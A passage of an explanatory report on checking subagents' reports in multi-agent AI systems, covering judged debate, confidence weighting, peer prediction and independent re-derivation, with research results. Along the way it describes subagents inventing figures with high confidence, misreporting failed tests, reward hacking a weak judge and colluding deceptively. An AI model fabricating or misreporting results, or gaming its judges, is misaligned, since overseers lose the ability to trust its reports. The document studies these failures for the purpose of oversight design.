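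A reader can check an argument in such a puzzle without any outside source. If one agent points out that two statements can't both be true, the others can check this by working through the statements. A correct argument therefore has an advantage that the urn model leaves out. In this respect, the puzzles are more like the company report's market-share inference than like its revenue figure.

Discussion alone probably does not explain all of these gains. Wu and colleagues had no control in which agents reconsidered each character without reading their peers' responses, and a stronger model could break ties in the final vote. Weak agents also rarely corrected themselves when the majority was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6 percent of such cases, compared with 34.4 percent for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents' reasoning ability mattered more than the number of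 rounds or the order of discussion.

### Two advocates and a judge without the text

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed judged debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They reasoned that a debater defending a false answer would face an equally capable opponent, and that a lie is easier to refute than to sustain.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge never saw the story. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified only if its words matched the text. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

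Debate was compared with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single agent that argues for one answer. That answer is correct half the time. Consultancy is similar to an orchestrator questioning the subagent that wrote a report.

| What the judge had | Language-model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

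The researchers then made the agents more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate with debaters but less accurate with consultants. A persuasive consultant arguing for a wrong answer can mislead the judge because no one replies. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can reply, so better arguing favours the side the text supports.

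### Newer results with weaker judges

Khan's judges couldn't see the document being debated. In most later experiments, the judge can see the material but has less knowledge or ability than the debaters, and the results are more mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic. Judges still did better with debate than with a consultant arguing for a randomly assigned answer, but they didn't consistently do better than when they answered the question on their own.

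Debate seems to help people judge claims when the debaters know more than they do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, while consultancy with a single adviser lowered it slightly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger effect with little-known scientific and technological developments. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, so they were still wrong more than two times in five. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

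Language models gained much less as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, two Gemini models showed no significant change, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger judges already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain, but they could still be misled. An orchestrator that doesn't know what a filing contains has more to gain, but the study doesn't test that situation because its debaters had no document to quote.

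Adding judges who confer brings back the problems of group debate. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. The starting accuracy was low because the prompts had given about half of these judges false beliefs. The advice to collect answers before sharing them therefore applies to judges too.

### What the judge has to do

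*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identified two conditions under which a weaker judge benefits from debate. A stronger model solved a programming or visual logic problem, and a critic of the same strength said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points compared with hearing only the solver, though one of these gains halved with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no benefit.

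In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection for itself. In the other pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less checking once a critic was present. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, checked the solution in 82 percent of reviewed cases after hearing only the solver, but in 31 percent after a full debate. It took the critic's objection as testimony and summarised it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The critic's advantage and the judge's own checking also always appeared together, so it is unclear from this study whether either would be enough alone.

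When the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions, which is what an orchestrator most needs. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges reached the same verdict with or without the later exchanges 94 to 99 percent of the time. An orchestrator can therefore ask for one critique and skip the rebuttals, at least for problems whose answers it can partly check.

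Giving a solver and a critic opposed incentives can help a judge, but it doesn't guarantee useful criticism. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions, with a weaker model as judge. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so each could gain only at the other's expense. Without a critic, the solver learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent rather than 72.6 percent.

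But in early trials the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer text. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also cut off some explanations that could have helped. Khan and colleagues also limited argument length.

### Holding a debate over the revenue figure

To settle the revenue figure by judged debate, an orchestrator could assign one subagent to defend $412 million and another to defend $389 million. Both would need access to the company's filings, since with only the orchestrator's brief they could only argue about which number sounds plausible. Each should succeed only if the other fails, because subagents that share the goal of finishing the report have little reason to look for each other's mistakes and may agree just to avoid conflict.

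Each debater should also have to quote the filing, and software that neither debater controls should check the quotations against the original. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in reading tests shrinks when the judge can see the text. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from debaters finding the relevant passages, and is lost if they don't quote them.

A verified quotation shows that a document contains certain words, not that they are true. If both subagents rely on the same inaccurate web page, the debater defending the $412 million figure can quote it word for word. The software must therefore check which document a quotation comes from, and the opponent must be allowed to challenge the source as well as the argument.

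Khan's debates also always included the right answer, but an orchestrator can't be sure that its subagents' reports do. If revenue was $401 million, a judge that must choose between $412 million and $389 million will accept a false claim however well the debate goes. The orchestrator should allow a verdict of "neither", and it can use a critic that can agree or disagree instead of one that must defend a particular figure.

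When the answer is a single number, opening the page a subagent cites takes less work than running a judged debate. Debate makes more sense when the answer depends on passages scattered through a long document. For example, the question might be whether the notes to a company's accounts justify counting a payment as this year's revenue. The debaters can find the few paragraphs that matter, and the orchestrator can read those instead of the whole filing.

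## Should reports be weighted by confidence or by track record?

A majority vote gives every subagent the same influence. An orchestrator that knew how reliable each subagent was could do better by giving more weight to the more reliable ones. A simple formula gives the best weights, but it requires the probability that each subagent is right about the claim in question, which the orchestrator rarely knows.

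### The best weights for independent voters

Suppose several subagents answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company has corrected its accounts. A subagent that is right with probability *p* says "yes" with probability *p* if the answer is yes, and with probability 1 − *p* if it is no. Its vote therefore has a likelihood ratio of *p* / (1 − *p*). If the subagents err independently, the orchestrator can multiply these ratios for the "yes" votes and divide by those for the "no" votes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote adds or subtracts a fixed weight:

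*weight = ln(p / (1 − p))*

The answer with the larger total is more probable. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) attributes this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these conditions.

A subagent that is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.20. Five subagents that are each right 60 percent of the time have a weight of 0.41 each, or 2.03 together. If the 90 percent subagent says "yes" and the other five say "no", the orchestrator should answer "yes", but with only 54 percent confidence. Over many questions, the weighted vote would be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a simple majority that settles ties with a coin toss.

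In this example the weighted vote always follows the best subagent. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the weighted vote beats the best subagent whenever the others' combined weight exceeds that subagent's. If all the subagents are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule becomes a simple majority. A subagent that is right half the time gets no weight, and one that is right 40 percent of the time gets a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

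The formula assumes that the subagents err independently, which they often don't. It also assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand, but the orchestrator can correct for this by adding the logarithm of the prior odds. Finally, it assumes that a subagent's "yes" and "no" are equally trustworthy. The subagent in the earlier example, which reported "tests pass" after 60 percent of failures, should get a weight of only 0.49 for that report, but 3.0 for "tests fail".

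The hardest assumption to meet is that *p* applies to the claim at hand. A subagent that is right 90 percent of the time may be almost always right when it has opened the correct document and almost always wrong when it hasn't.

### Where the probability could come from

An orchestrator has four main ways to estimate *p*. A subagent that is confidently wrong can do well on all of them.

| Source | What it measures | How it can mislead |
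|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The number a model writes when asked how sure it is | A model can make up this number as easily as it makes up a revenue figure |
| Token probabilities | How strongly the model favoured the words of its answer | Once its reasoning mentions $412 million, the model is almost certain to repeat it |
| Agreement across repeated samples | How often the same model gives the same answer when it tries again | A false web page or a habitual misreading causes the same mistake every time |
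| Past results | How often the subagent was right on similar tasks | An average doesn't show which individual answers are wrong |

Repeated sampling has the best chance of exposing an invented figure, because a number with no source may change from one attempt to the next. But each attempt has to start in a fresh context, because the model will probably repeat the number if its earlier reasoning is included.

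Confidence scores can be good in two ways. They are calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the answers given with 70 percent confidence are right. They discriminate if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. A subagent that is right 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the orchestrator choose which of its claims to believe.

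Developers can improve calibration by using questions with known answers. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. It can make two agents' scores comparable, but it normally leaves the ranking of each agent's answers unchanged. If a subagent gives invented findings the same scores as real ones, Platt scaling will not separate them.

Stated confidence is also a weak signal in long tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that their stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

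### How often the correct model was more confident

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) tested whether confidence helps two models settle a disagreement. GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4 on four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Each model gave a reason, an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100, then revised them over two rounds. If the models still disagreed, the system chose the answer with the higher score.

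The scores came from the models' own statements or from the token probabilities of their answers. The table shows the results of debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on general-knowledge questions from MMLU, with scores taken from token probabilities. The middle columns cover cases where only one model was right and the two models' scores differed.

| Confidence scores | Correct model more confident, before debate | Correct model more confident, after one round | Final accuracy |
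|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.5% |
| Raw | 60.8% | 27.3% | 80.1% |
| Platt-scaled | 66.8% | 57.5% | 83.5% |

After one round of debate with raw confidence scores, the wrong model had the higher score in 72 of 99 cases, so an orchestrator would have done better choosing at random than trusting the more confident model. Platt scaling corrected this, but the correct model still had the higher score in only 57.5 percent of cases. Disagreements that remain after a round of debate are probably harder than the rest, and they are the ones an orchestrator most needs help with.

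The final choice between the two answers accounts for only part of the rise in accuracy. Each model's own accuracy also rose by two or three points when it had access to calibrated scores during the debate.

The benefit of calibration varied by benchmark. For the same pair, Platt scaling of token probabilities raised accuracy from 69.4 to 74.7 percent on a set of long calculations, but barely changed it on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (77.8 percent with raw scores, 77.7 with scaled ones). Even on the calculations, Phi-4 scored higher alone (76.0 percent) than in any of the debates (at most 74.8 percent).

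### Training agents to state and use confidence

Models can also learn to give better confidence scores. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They converted each score to a probability *w* and made the reward proportional to ln *w* for a right answer and ln(1 − *w*) for a wrong one. An agent that claims 90 percent confidence loses 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. On average, it does best by stating its true probability of being right. They also rewarded the models for answering correctly after reading other agents' answers and scores, which taught them to use confidence scores.

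The researchers also extended the urn model from the previous section, in which agents gain nothing on average from discussion. If confident answers add more balls to the urn, and confident answers are more often right, then the average belief in the right answer rises with each round. This improvement depends on the second condition, because if the agents are most confident about claims they made up, the same mechanism spreads those claims.

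In the experiments, five copies of a model debated for five rounds. Some debates began with a deliberately varied set of answers, chosen from ten candidates. Averaging over the six benchmarks gives these accuracies:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
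| Varied start, trained to pick the best answer without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Varied start, trained confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

With trained confidence, debate went from doing worse than voting to doing slightly better. The last two rows give the fairest estimate of how much confidence contributed, because both methods include training and a varied start. The difference is 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The models could answer the test questions from memory or by reasoning. The training did not cover reports about documents, so it's unclear whether a subagent trained this way would express doubt about a filing it never opened.

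### Combining the confidence of two agents

If two subagents give the same answer with 80 percent confidence each, adding their log-odds gives the orchestrator 94 percent confidence in that answer, provided that the scores are calibrated and the errors independent. If they disagree, one with 80 percent confidence and the other with 60, subtracting the log-odds gives 73 percent for the more confident subagent's answer.

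*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) tested this method on five benchmarks, with six pairs of open models for each. Each agent answered, read the other's reasoning and answered again. The system kept an agent's second answer only if the agent's confidence had risen by more than a learned threshold, then combined the two agents' log-odds.

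The combined scores were too high, as expected from agents that share errors and have read each other's reasoning. The researchers therefore multiplied the total log-odds by a discount fitted to questions with known answers. In 118 of 120 cases the best discount was below 1, and the median was 0.65. At that value, if two agents agree and each is 80 percent confident, their combined confidence should be 86 percent rather than 94. For the main version of the method, the discount cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 to 5.5 percentage points when confidence was measured by token probabilities, and from 11 to 6 when the agents stated it.

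The method mainly improved the system's estimate of when it was right. Its answers scored between 0.9 points lower and 3.4 points higher than those of the better single model, depending on the benchmark. An orchestrator can still use better confidence scores to send the least certain answers for checking. But a discount of 0.65 is an average over many questions, so it discounts too much if two subagents read different filings and too little if both copied the same web page.

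### Weights from past results

A track record doesn't depend on what a subagent thinks of itself, but a short one can be misleading. If a subagent has answered ten questions and got them all right, its estimated accuracy is 100 percent and its weight is infinite, so it would outvote any number of others. Berend and Kontorovich derive a safer weight by starting from a prior belief about accuracy. If every accuracy is equally likely beforehand, the weight after *k* right answers out of *m* is:

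*weight = ln((k + 1) / (m − k + 1))*

A subagent with ten right answers out of ten then gets a weight of 2.40, the same as one known to be right 92 percent of the time. In the paper's simulations with five experts of random ability, the weight based on the raw record outperformed a much cruder formula only after about 60 past answers per expert, while the safer weight outperformed both at every sample size.

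The record also has to come from similar tasks. In *Roundtable Policy*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2025) scored each agent separately in each subject. Gemini 2.0 averaged 75 in geoscience but 50 in mathematics, where Llama 3.3 averaged 87. A central model then read these scores alongside the agents' new answers and wrote a combined answer. The paper reports an average improvement of 13 percent over the individual agents on science questions. But the best single agent, GPT-4o, averaged 80.0 across the nine subjects, compared with 82.9 for the combined answers, so an orchestrator that used GPT-4o alone would have got most of that benefit.

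Language models graded the answers in that study, which is a risky way to build a track record. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model judging other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. It also underrates more accurate models. An orchestrator should therefore base its track records on grounded checks, even if that leaves it with fewer checks.

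### Estimating reliability without known answers

Even when nobody knows the right answers, an orchestrator may be able to estimate subagents' accuracy from how often they agree. Two independent subagents that are right 90 and 80 percent of the time will give the same answer to 74 percent of yes-or-no questions, because they are both right 72 percent of the time and both wrong 2 percent of the time. With a third independent subagent that is right 70 percent of the time, the other two pairs agree on 66 and 62 percent of questions. The orchestrator can work backwards from these three agreement rates to the three accuracies.

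Dawid and Skene published a general method for doing this in 1979, and *SkillAggregation* (2024) describes a version for language models that judge answers. For yes-or-no questions it works as follows:

1. Make a first guess at the answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and calculate how often each subagent says "yes" when the answer is yes and "no" when it is no.
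3. Use these rates to weight the votes, and recalculate the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change, then choose the more probable answer to each question.

The method can detect that a subagent is careless, or that it says "yes" too readily, without anyone checking its answers. But three subagents that are right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time agree with one another exactly as often as three that are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, so the votes alone can't show whether the group is mostly right or mostly wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to language-model judges, resolves this by choosing the interpretation that agrees with the majority.

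A shared error can reverse the accuracy estimates. Suppose five subagents answer 100 questions. Three rely on a website that is wrong on 30 of them, while the other two read the filings and are always right. The majority vote is wrong on those 30 questions, so Step 2 estimates that the website readers are 100 percent accurate and the filings readers 70 percent, when the reverse is true. Step 3 then gives the website readers even more weight, and repeating the steps doesn't correct the error.

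The method assumes that the voters err independently once the right answer is fixed. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends a similar assumption for paid online workers, who usually don't know one another and work in different places. That defense is weaker for subagents that run on the same model and use the same search engine, because they may make the same mistakes.

In tests on language models, weighting answers by estimated accuracy produced modest gains. Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracy of GPT-4o and three smaller models from how often their answers matched, then applied the log-odds weights. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 89.3 percent with a simple majority to 90.4 percent, still below the best single model's 91.0 percent. The gains were larger for some groups of weaker or less evenly matched models.

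On the 13,886 questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer, a simple majority was right 17.2 percent of the time and the weighted vote 24.8 percent. The weighted vote did better but still chose a wrong answer about three times out of four.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction is another way to score agents without knowing the truth. An agent earns a high score if its answer helps a separate model, called the expert, predict what other agents will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, calculate the score for each pair of agents as:

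*score = ln(probability of B's answer after reading A's) − ln(probability of B's answer before)*

If reading A's answer raises the expert's probability for B's answer from 20 to 60 percent, A scores ln 3, or about 1.10. The system repeats this for every pair. The idea is that an agent that understands a question can help the expert predict both the right answer and the likely mistakes, while an evasive or invented answer helps little.

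If all the agents and experts share the same prior beliefs, the method mathematically guarantees that no agent can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour gives any agent a higher expected score. The researchers tested the method by training Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then training it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was a model with only 135 million parameters.

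But the guarantee concerns honesty rather than truth. A subagent that honestly reports what it read on a false web page is doing what the method is designed to encourage. If four subagents read that page and a fifth reads the filing, each of the four answers predicts the other three very well, but the fifth answer predicts none of them, so the fifth subagent will get the lowest score.

The guarantee doesn't cover agents that deceive together. In one test with four agents, the scores favoured the deceptive agents once they made up half the group, although a smaller expert did better. Average scores correlated positively with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). A company's revenue is much closer to general knowledge than to mathematics, so this method is poorly suited to the $412 million figure.

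The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, is meant to find the right answer even when only a minority gives it. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The rule chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose many websites repeat a wrong revenue figure for a company. People who have read the company's filing know the right figure but expect most others to give the wrong one, and those who know only the wrong figure expect nearly everyone to agree with them. If the group predicts that 10 percent of people will give the right figure and 30 percent do, the rule chooses that figure.

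This works only if some subagents know the right answer and also know that others are likely to get it wrong. If all five subagents have read the same false page, they will all correctly predict agreement, so nothing will look surprising.

In a simulation by Ai and colleagues, a version of the rule scored 79.9 percent, compared with 85.1 percent for a simple majority. The simulation used four agents that were right 60 to 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. But the researchers calculated the agents' predictions from past patterns of agreement instead of asking the agents for them. The agents also erred independently, so the simulation left out the kind of widespread mistake the rule is meant to fix. The result is a reason not to use the rule by default, but it doesn't show whether the rule could expose such a mistake.

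Testing the subagents on a few questions with known answers, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, would reveal shared mistakes that all these methods can miss.

### The weight of an invented figure

Suppose the finance subagent invents a revenue figure of $412 million and says it is 95 percent sure. The competitors subagent, which has read a filing but worries that it may be for the wrong year, says it is 80 percent sure of $389 million. If one of the two figures must be right, an orchestrator that weights them by log-odds (2.94 and 1.39) would give the invented figure an 83 percent chance. This is a realistic danger because fabricated values rarely come with a warning.

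Track records would not help much. If the finance subagent has been right about 98 percent of revenue figures and the competitors subagent about 90 percent, the orchestrator's estimate of the chance that the invented figure is correct rises slightly, to 84 percent. The finance subagent's weight of 3.89 comes from reporting figures from filings, but it gets the same weight on the rare occasion when it makes one up.

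A more useful record would separate claims by the evidence behind them. In the earlier calculation, the tool returned the filing nine times out of ten, and the subagent sometimes invented a figure when it didn't. A log recorded by the surrounding software can show whether the tool returned the filing. The orchestrator should give the subagent's figure a high weight if it did, and no weight if the tool returned an empty page, however good the subagent's average is. Without such a log, the orchestrator will give an invented figure the same weight as a real one until someone opens the filing.

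## When does having another agent redo the work help?

An orchestrator that doubts the $412 million revenue figure can ask another agent to check it. How much this helps depends mostly on whether the second agent gets only the finance subagent's report, both the report and the filing, or only the original question.

### Reviewing, checking and re-deriving

In a review, the second agent reads only the report, so it can check the report only for internal consistency and against what it already knows. If the finance subagent reported a 9 percent rise from $350 million to $412 million, the reviewer would catch the error, because the rise is nearly 18 percent. But it would not catch invented figures of $378 million and $412 million, because the rise between them is 9 percent.

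In a grounded check, the second agent gets the claim and access to the source. It opens the filing and looks for $412 million. This catches an invented figure and takes little work if the report cites a page. But if $412 million is on the cited page as the previous year's revenue, an agent looking for that number will find it and may not check the year.

In independent re-derivation, the second agent gets the original question, "What was the company's revenue last year?", but not the first answer. It has to find the filing and choose the right year and line itself, so it may expose a wrong choice that checking the cited page would miss. This takes about as much work as answering the question the first time, and if the answers differ, the orchestrator learns only that at least one of the agents is wrong.

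When two agents report the same figure, the match can be strong evidence that the figure is right. Suppose the second agent finds the right figure nine times in ten, but would repeat a figure the first agent had invented only one time in a thousand. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 900 in favor of the figure being right. As with votes, the ratio falls close to 1 if both agents would have opened the same false web page.

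A blind review can achieve more when the report contains everything needed to judge it, as a mathematical proof does but a report about a company rarely does. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts how Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles spent a year trying to fix it.

### Giving later agents the original problem

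Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, measured how much an agent benefits from access to the original problem. Re-derivability is their term for the extent to which an agent can use that problem to rebuild what it needs.

One experiment used a chain of four agents to solve 120 problems from GSM-Hard. The first agent extracted the facts, the second set up the calculation, the third computed the result and the fourth formatted the answer. Each agent after the first saw only the previous agent's message. The researchers then planted a false step and a wrong answer in the first agent's message, and also gave the original problem to none, one, two or three of the later agents.

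The main measure is retention, the accuracy with the fault divided by the accuracy of the same arrangement without it. On the main model, Qwen3-14B, retention rose from 0.368 when no later agent was given the problem to 0.692 when all three were. The table gives the underlying accuracies for all four models, along with two comparisons explained below.

| Model | Chain, no fault | Chain with fault | Fault, problem given to three later agents | Fault, inspector with the problem | One agent alone, no fault |
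|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 60.0% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 58.3% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 36.7% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

Most of the benefit came from giving the problem to the agent that received the faulty message. For Qwen3-14B, this alone raised retention to 0.762 and accuracy to 53 percent, and it took about 60 extra tokens in a chain that used about 918. Giving the problem to the other two agents as well raised accuracy to 60 percent, but retention fell slightly because the chain without the fault improved more.

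Giving the later agents the problem text made up for damage from the fault and for information the chain lost even without one. Without a fault, it raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 57 to 87 percent. With the fault, the gain was larger, at 39 points, but the difference between the two gains is not statistically significant. A simpler chain of three agents gives clearer evidence that the text repairs the fault's damage, because there it made no difference to Qwen3-14B's accuracy without a fault and added 43 points with one.

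Bu and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt helps regardless of its content by giving the later agents the problem with some or all of its words replaced by blanks. They divided each accuracy by that of the fully informed chain without a fault. For Qwen3-14B, this ratio was 0.221 with every word blank, 0.433 with half the words visible and 0.692 with all of them visible. Accuracy was no better with a fully blanked problem (19 percent) than with no problem text (21 percent).

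Sending the later agents more of the conversation was no substitute for sending them the original problem. When they already had the problem, adding all the earlier messages, including the fault, made no detectable difference on three models and lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.5 points. To help a later subagent recover from an earlier mistake, an orchestrator should send it the original task before sending a longer transcript.

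In the last column of the table, a single agent that read the problem and answered it once did better than the faultless chain on three models, and on Phi-4 the difference was not statistically significant. The three-agent chain only matched the single agent. Some tasks need several agents because one call can't hold all the tools or material, and a full company report may be one of them. But one agent can look up a single figure in that report from scratch, without repeating the whole process that produced it.

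### An inspector without the problem

Bu and colleagues also added an inspector to the faulty chain. When the inspector could see the original problem, accuracy rose by 28 to 61 points, depending on the model. When it could not, it didn't change any answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong with either Qwen model, and it made the faulty chain slightly worse with Llama.

Adding a blind inspector as a precaution can also damage good work. On chains with no fault, it lowered accuracy by 19 points with Phi-4 and 13 with Llama.

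When the inspector could see the problem, it was nearly as accurate as one agent working alone, and on Phi-4 it was slightly more accurate. It had probably solved the problem again instead of examining the chain's work. If so, an orchestrator could have gotten most of the inspector's benefit by asking a fresh agent the original question.

These were fairly small open models with extended reasoning switched off, and a program could check the answers to all the tasks. Stronger models may find more inconsistencies in a report. But the blind inspector had difficulty because it lacked information, and a stronger model can overcome that only if it already knows the missing facts.

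### Does it matter if the second agent sees the first answer?

A second agent that has everything it needs to find the right answer can still fail because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an answer one has already seen. In another of Bu and colleagues' tests, about moving around a grid, Phi-4's chain solved every problem without the fault but only 6 percent with it. All three later agents had the original problem, but they also had the wrong message and evidently relied on it.

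But removing a wrong message doesn't always help. On GSM-Hard, the researchers replaced the wrong message with meaningless text of the same length, while the later agents could still see the problem. Phi-4's accuracy rose by 24 points, as one would expect if the message had been anchoring Phi-4. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 19 points, and the other two models showed no clear change.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) compared redoing a task from scratch with checking the first answer. In their test, ToxicBench, agents answer questions about small tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. Software between the agent and its tool alters what the tool returns but leaves the table intact. It might list Store B's $450,000 under Store A, which an agent won't notice if it only checks whether the amount is plausible.

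Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 118 tasks under four procedures. With two attempts, the system always used the second answer.

| Procedure | What the second attempt received | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | – | 89% |
| Fresh second attempt | The question | 100% |
| Check of the first answer | The question and the first answer, labelled as an untrusted claim | 90% |
| Check with a checklist | The same, plus a list of things to verify, such as units and labels | 97% |

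Much of the fresh attempt's apparent advantage over the plain check may come from the automatic scoring. When people graded 20 of the tasks, they found that the check had got all 20 right, which put it level with the fresh attempt. The automatic scorer had credited the check with 16. It may have misidentified an agent's final answer when the response also discussed a claim the agent had rejected.

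Under both procedures, the agent could also easily find the correct value, because the software corrupted only the first relevant result and anything the agent looked up later was correct. Tao and Yin varied how much of the data was corrupted in a separate test with 24 tasks, each repeated twice. With clean data, fresh attempts were right 48 times out of 48 and reviews of the earlier work were right 47 times. When every relevant value was corrupt, neither was ever right.

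In another 1,572 runs, the software could also corrupt later results. In 101 of these runs, agents checked the false answer and still adopted it, and in 78 of those, every relevant follow-up check had returned corrupt data. A second agent's evidence therefore seems to matter much more than whether it has seen the first answer.

Showing the agent the first answer saved very little time. The check took an average of 34 seconds and the fresh attempt 36, compared with 17 for a single attempt. Since the times are so close, an orchestrator should usually withhold the first answer so that anchoring can't affect the second. A grounded check is better when the report cites an exact page, since opening one page takes much less work than starting again. Tao and Yin point out that an earlier answer can also focus the check.

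### Two computations with the same wrong definition

Two technically unrelated methods can make the same mistake. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a case from a project that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, each with about 70,000 entries. Part of the project was to count the objects that one catalogue lists as still in orbit and the other lists as gone.

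The project's software made this count twice, once with a Python program that read the catalogue files and once with database queries on a graph of 2.3 million facts. It would stop with an error if the two methods differed on any of seven counts. It reported that all seven agreed, but three were wrong. Both methods found 932 disagreements between the catalogues, while the best later figure is 220.

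The cause was a list, used by both methods, of the status codes for objects that were gone. The software treated every other code as "in orbit", but some of those codes mark the end of one phase of a flight. For example, one catalogue closes its record of Gemini 8 when the spacecraft docks with another vehicle, while the other catalogue records its landing. Both records are right, but the software counted them as a contradiction.

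Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Rovai connects it to software research from the 1980s, when Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program don't fail independently. Theoretical work from the same decade explained this by the fact that some inputs are hard for everyone. The satellite case was more extreme, because the two methods could never have disagreed about a status code. A third check found 3,564 problems, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts, but this apparent confirmation was guaranteed because the check had examined the same graph.

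Rovai found the mistake by reading the catalogue's definitions of its codes and examining the unexplained disagreements. The correction reduced the count to 261, which was also wrong. It treated every exploded or collided object as destroyed, but for most of the objects affected, a file the project had never read listed a later phase in orbit. Finding errors of meaning requires going back to the source, but the second reading can also be wrong.

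Rovai then showed three Claude models the faulty program and asked them to write a second method for the same count. Some prompts asked for an independent method, some forbade shared code, and some included the catalogue's own definitions. Of the 75 resulting programs, 72 returned the wrong count of 932. The definitions hardly helped, since 29 of the 30 programs written with them were among those 72. In the remaining one, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly noted that an exploded object continues as debris, but handled the explosion code just as the original program did. That program returned no number only because it stopped at two codes with an undocumented question mark. Only one of the 75 programs would have exposed the mistake, because it stopped and listed the codes that nobody had classified, including those for explosions and docking.

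In this experiment, asking an agent to work independently achieved little when the prompt also contained the first agent's definitions. Every model had seen the original method, and none could open any files, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would do with only the question and the data. That would be closer to redoing the work independently.

### What has to differ

A second derivation can repeat an error in the first if both use the same source, method, interpretation or model. The table applies this to the company's revenue.

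| What the two agents share | A mistake both could make | What the orchestrator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Source | They read the same web page, which wrongly gives $412 million | Send the second agent to the filing |
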